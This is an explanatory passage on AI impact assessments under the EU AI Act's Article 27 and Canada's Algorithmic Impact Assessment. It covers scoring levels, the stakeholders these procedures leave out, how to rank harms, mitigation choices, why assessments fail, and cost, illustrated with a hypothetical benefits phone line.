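The AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, except systems for critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

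The list in Annex III classifies systems by use, so a language tool is not on it merely because it processes language. The list includes software that screens job applications, marks students' work, assesses eligibility for public benefits or classifies emergency calls. It does not include general-purpose translators or forums' abuse filters as such. Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" would therefore probably have fallen outside Article 27, even though it led to an arrest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's amendments in the text of the Act, which makes it convenient for checking the wording.

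The benefits line is a borderline case. If the line only reads out the status of claims and books appointments, the office could argue that it doesn't judge eligibility. That argument is much weaker if staff rely on the line's summaries to decide whom to pay. Leaving the final decision to an adviser wouldn't help the office avoid the duty. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's guidelines.

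Private employers are a large gap in Article 27. A city council that scores job interviews with software would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket using the same high-risk system normally wouldn't, because it doesn't provide a public service.

The assessment has to contain:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that setting
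- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, and update the assessment when something in it changes. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but one from a city without a strong local dialect would be a poor guide to the benefits line.

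Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, report the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's objection that Article 27 raises awareness of who could be affected but doesn't require organisations to rate how severe and how likely the harm to each right is. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a careful assessor would cover both, but others could list "discrimination" without rating either.

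As of December 2026, the duty doesn't yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that opens a covered phone line in November 2027 could have over two years longer to comply than one that opens the same line a month later.

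The new law also lets organisations refer to or copy from a data protection assessment they have already made. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that reduces the assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, because a data protection assessment might cover in detail how long the office keeps recordings but omit that dialect speakers lose their payments.

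### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people. This applies to systems that make or support a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169. If the benefits line belonged to a federal department, its score might look like this:

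| Risk area | Highest possible score | Benefits line (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The line scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at the third of four levels. The table below combines the score bands with requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in early 2024, and from the Secretariat's later guide to peer review. Departments should check the current directive for changes.

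| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one | A person decides | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | At least two | A person decides | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

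From Level II upwards, the department also has to tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system.

Measures to reduce risk can lower a project's level only if they earn at least 80% of the 77 points available for them. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw score. The benefits line stays at Level III with 61 points, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. That one extra point, which could come from better documentation, would remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

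A worse problem is that a team can face fewer requirements when it knows less about its tool. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If the benefits office had never investigated matters worth six of its 90 points, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and again be placed at Level II.

Outside review should catch some of these mistakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the answers first, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy. But Level I projects don't need a reviewer, so nobody has to check a project wrongly rated Level I.

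Canada publishes its assessments. The Open Government Portal has one for a pilot of Knockri, a hiring tool that analyses interview answers. Another, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a tool that helps manage employment insurance work. This tool isn't described as a language tool, but its assessment shows how a score leads to requirements. Its raw score was 30, about 18% of the current maximum. Its measures to reduce risk scored 29 points, too few for a deduction. It was rated Level I, which requires no expert review or public notice. According to the assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client enquires about it, but a client who has never heard of the tool may not know there is a reason to enquire.

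Comparisons between years need care because the scoring has changed. Officials call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

### Whom the two procedures leave out

Bender's six positions show where an organisation could complete either procedure and still miss people:

| Position | Article 27 | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Users by choice | Covered if use is likely to affect them | Covered as clients |
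| Users not by choice | Covered, with no requirement to record choice | Covered as clients |
| Harmed individuals | Covered | Clear for clients, less so for people they mention |
| Harmed communities | Covered as "groups" | Covered as "communities" |
| Annotators | Left out | Left out |
| Unwitting data contributors | Left out | Covered only through privacy and data quality |

Article 27 leaves out the last two positions because it concerns the effects of using a system, and people in those positions can be harmed while the supplier is building it. Other rules, such as data protection and employment law, may protect them, but the assessment can be complete without mentioning these people.

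Canada's tool focuses on the client who is subject to a decision. It also covers effects on the rights, health and economic interests of individuals and communities. Those individuals could include a caller's former husband, but a team thinking about clients could easily forget him. An organisation using either procedure should therefore attach its own list of stakeholders and state how much choice each group has.

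### A report for several sets of rules

An organisation may have to satisfy several frameworks at once. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, designed one report based on the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, revised it with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. It has five sections:

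1. the system's use, components, data, test results and team
2. risks, each with a likelihood and a level
3. measures to reduce them
4. benefits
5. governance, including how to report a problem.

The second section uses Weidinger and colleagues' three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Practitioners found the layers easier to use than the lists of affected parties in the legal texts.

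The researchers filled in the report for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared it with a conventional report on the same app, rating 12 statements from 1 to 5. The new report averaged between 3.87 and 4.12 on the four design goals, and completeness scored lowest. Participants rated it more complete and broader in coverage than the conventional report. Both reports did well on ease of use. Six participants wanted software to help fill in the new report, and one compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was finding teams with the skills to do the assessment.

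This evidence is modest. The two reports had nearly the same content, apart from the list of benefits, so the study mostly compared ways of presenting it. The paper describes the eight practitioners as new to the project, but their listed ages, jobs and expertise almost exactly match those of eight people who had helped design the template. No participant took part as an employee whom the app would monitor. The study also didn't examine whether the report led anyone to find more harms or make a different decision.

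### Ranking the harms

A team can rarely deal with every harm at once. It can rank them by severity, likelihood, reversibility and how much choice the affected people have:

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Reversibility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violent partner overhears a caller's new address | Very high | Perhaps 1 caller in 50,000 | Irreversible | No alternative |
| A dialect speaker loses a valid claim | High | 12% of the group | The office can restore the payment, but perhaps not a lost home | No alternative |
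| The office investigates a caller's former husband by mistake | Moderate | Unknown | Mostly reversible | No knowledge |
| A caller who could use the website sits through a long menu | Low | Common | Reversible | Free choice |

It seems better to rank harms first by severity and reversibility, because ranking by likelihood alone would put the long menu near the top and the overheard address at the bottom. A grave and irreversible harm needs a preventive measure, or a written reason for not having one, even if it is rare. Among harms of similar severity, those that people can't avoid should come first. The team can then use likelihood to decide how to divide its remaining time and money.

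Adding up scores can hide a grave harm to a few people. Suppose the office gives one point to every caller who has to ring twice and 1,000 points to a caller whose violent partner finds her. It compares two versions of the line over 50,000 callers:

| | Reads addresses aloud | Never reads addresses aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who ring twice | 500 | 2,000 |
| Callers whose partner finds them | 1 | 0 |
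| Total points | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The version that reads addresses aloud has the lower total, so the office would choose it and put one woman in danger to spare 1,500 people a second call. Giving her 10,000 points would reverse the result, but the decision would then depend on a number somebody picked. The total also doesn't show that the office is trading her safety against other people's convenience.

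Canada's scoring has the same weakness, because low scores for data and design can pull down the total for a project that seriously affects people. A project with the maximum 52 points for impact and zero in every other area would score only 31%, which is Level II. This is an extreme example, since no real project would score zero in every other area.

The rule can't forbid all trade-offs either, since no option is free of risk. A human adviser may also read an address aloud, and without a phone line many people could lose their payments. The rule can still require the team to show each grave harm separately, look for a cheap way to prevent it, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

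### Choosing what to do

Release and refusal are not the only options, and a team can combine several:

| Decision | When it suits | On the benefits line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | No change would prevent a grave harm, or something simpler works | Hire more staff for the phone queue |
| Restrict the use | Only some uses are harmful | Book appointments but don't read out personal details |
| Change the process | The harm depends on what people do with the output | Check a summary against the recording before stopping a payment |
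| Keep a human route | Some people can't use the tool or don't want to | Let callers ask for a person at the start of the call |
| Seek consent | People can refuse without losing anything | Ask after the call whether the supplier may keep the recording |
| Compensate | Money can repair the harm | Pay the missed benefit and any late fees |
| Release | Someone with authority accepts the remaining harms | Open the line and check lost claims every month |

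Consent can't justify a harm to callers who have no alternative, and nobody can ask a caller's former husband for his consent before she mentions him. Compensation helps someone who paid a late fee but not a woman whose partner has found her. Consent and compensation therefore work best alongside measures that prevent harm.

A way to reach a person needs as much design as the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, makes this point about human oversight in general. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where automated decision-making (ADM) poses a high risk. For the benefits line, the office would have to estimate how many callers will ask for a person and employ enough staff to answer them.

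### How assessments fail

Many assessments come too late to change much. Bogucka and colleagues observe that organisations usually carry them out just before deployment, to comply with the law. Article 27 permits this, since it requires only that the assessment happen before deployment. Canada's instructions are better on this point because they call for one assessment at the start of the design phase and another of the finished system.

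Under both procedures, the organisation that plans to use the tool also assesses it, so the assessor often wants the tool to go ahead. Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge that staff may be afraid to report bad effects. Outside reviewers help, but they can have conflicts of interest too. The Canadian guide lists payment, personal ties and earlier work on the system as possible conflicts, and warns against departments reviewing each other's projects. Under the guide, a department still chooses its own reviewer and pays any fee.

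Without publication, the people affected can't challenge an assessment or even learn that a system exists. *When is a decision automated* reports that the UK Home Office used a tool from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. The practice stayed unknown until a migrants' organisation and a law firm challenged it in 2020. Article 27 doesn't require the whole assessment to be published, although the Act's registration rules require public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database. That summary could be based on a document the public can't read, because organisations can now refer to data protection assessments, and ECNL points out in *AI Omnibus* that these aren't published.

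An assessment may also have no power to stop a tool. Article 27 requires organisations to notify the regulator, but they do not have to wait for its approval. In Canada, only systems at Levels III and IV need special approval, and at Level III it comes from the head of the department that wants the system. It is also not always clear what would count as failing. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, said in testimony on openparliament.ca that people looked for an acceptable standard to meet but nobody had developed one.

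Even a mandatory procedure needs someone to enforce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed increasing and verifying departments' compliance as one goal, and proposed a report signed by the official responsible for each system. A signature makes it easier to hold someone to account, but the official who signs has a reason to report no problems.

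### Whether assessments are worth the cost

Companies and public bodies complain that assessments take a lot of work and prevent little harm. Some evidence supports the first complaint. Zhang and colleagues describe manual assessments as costly and slow, and note that one Dutch method needs in-depth research, fieldwork and several kinds of expert. The EU said it made this year's changes partly because the compliance burden was heavier than expected, though it blamed late technical standards and late national arrangements rather than impact assessments in particular. According to ECNL, some industry groups wanted to abolish the fundamental rights assessment.

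There is little evidence either way on whether impact assessments prevent harm. By 2021 there were at least 38 methods of assessing AI's impact, but Bogucka and colleagues found that the people who design them seldom publish evaluations of them.

One reply is that organisations can do less work when the risk is lower. Canada requires less of low-risk projects, the EU allows organisations to reuse earlier work, and software can draft parts of an assessment for people to check. Another reply is that the cost can be weighed against the harm prevented. Suppose the benefits office spends 300 hours on its assessment at $50 an hour, or $15,000. As a result, it starts ringing people back after failed calls, which takes 117 hours a month, or $5,850, and saves 370 claims. Each claim saved costs about $56 in the first month, including the assessment, and about $16 in later months.

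The calculation holds only if the assessment leads to the change. If the office has no money left to ring people back, it has spent $15,000 and saved no claims. The complaint is therefore strong against assessments that come late or that nobody has to act on, but it is a weak reason to abolish those that can still change the tool.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, has drafted rules for public bodies that address several of these failures. Its *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* provide for early screening, expert audits, publication, repeat assessments, a supervisory authority and complaints. The rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

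### How an outsider can judge an assessment

A journalist, councillor or advice worker can learn a good deal from the document without technical knowledge. These are good signs:

- The first version is older than the contract, and a later one covers the system as built.
- It names the assessors, who paid them and who made the final decision.
- It covers people whom the official form leaves out, such as annotators.
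- It marks unknown answers as unknown and gives a date for finding out.
- The worst harm to any one group appears on its own as well as in a total.
- It includes the reviewers' objections and the organisation's replies.
- It states what result would stop the tool, and who has the authority to stop it.

An organisation can write all this down after deciding, so the outsider should compare the assessment with other records. If the council's minutes show that it voted in March to close the front desk, and the assessment's first entry about keeping the desk open is dated June, the office probably never treated that as a real option.
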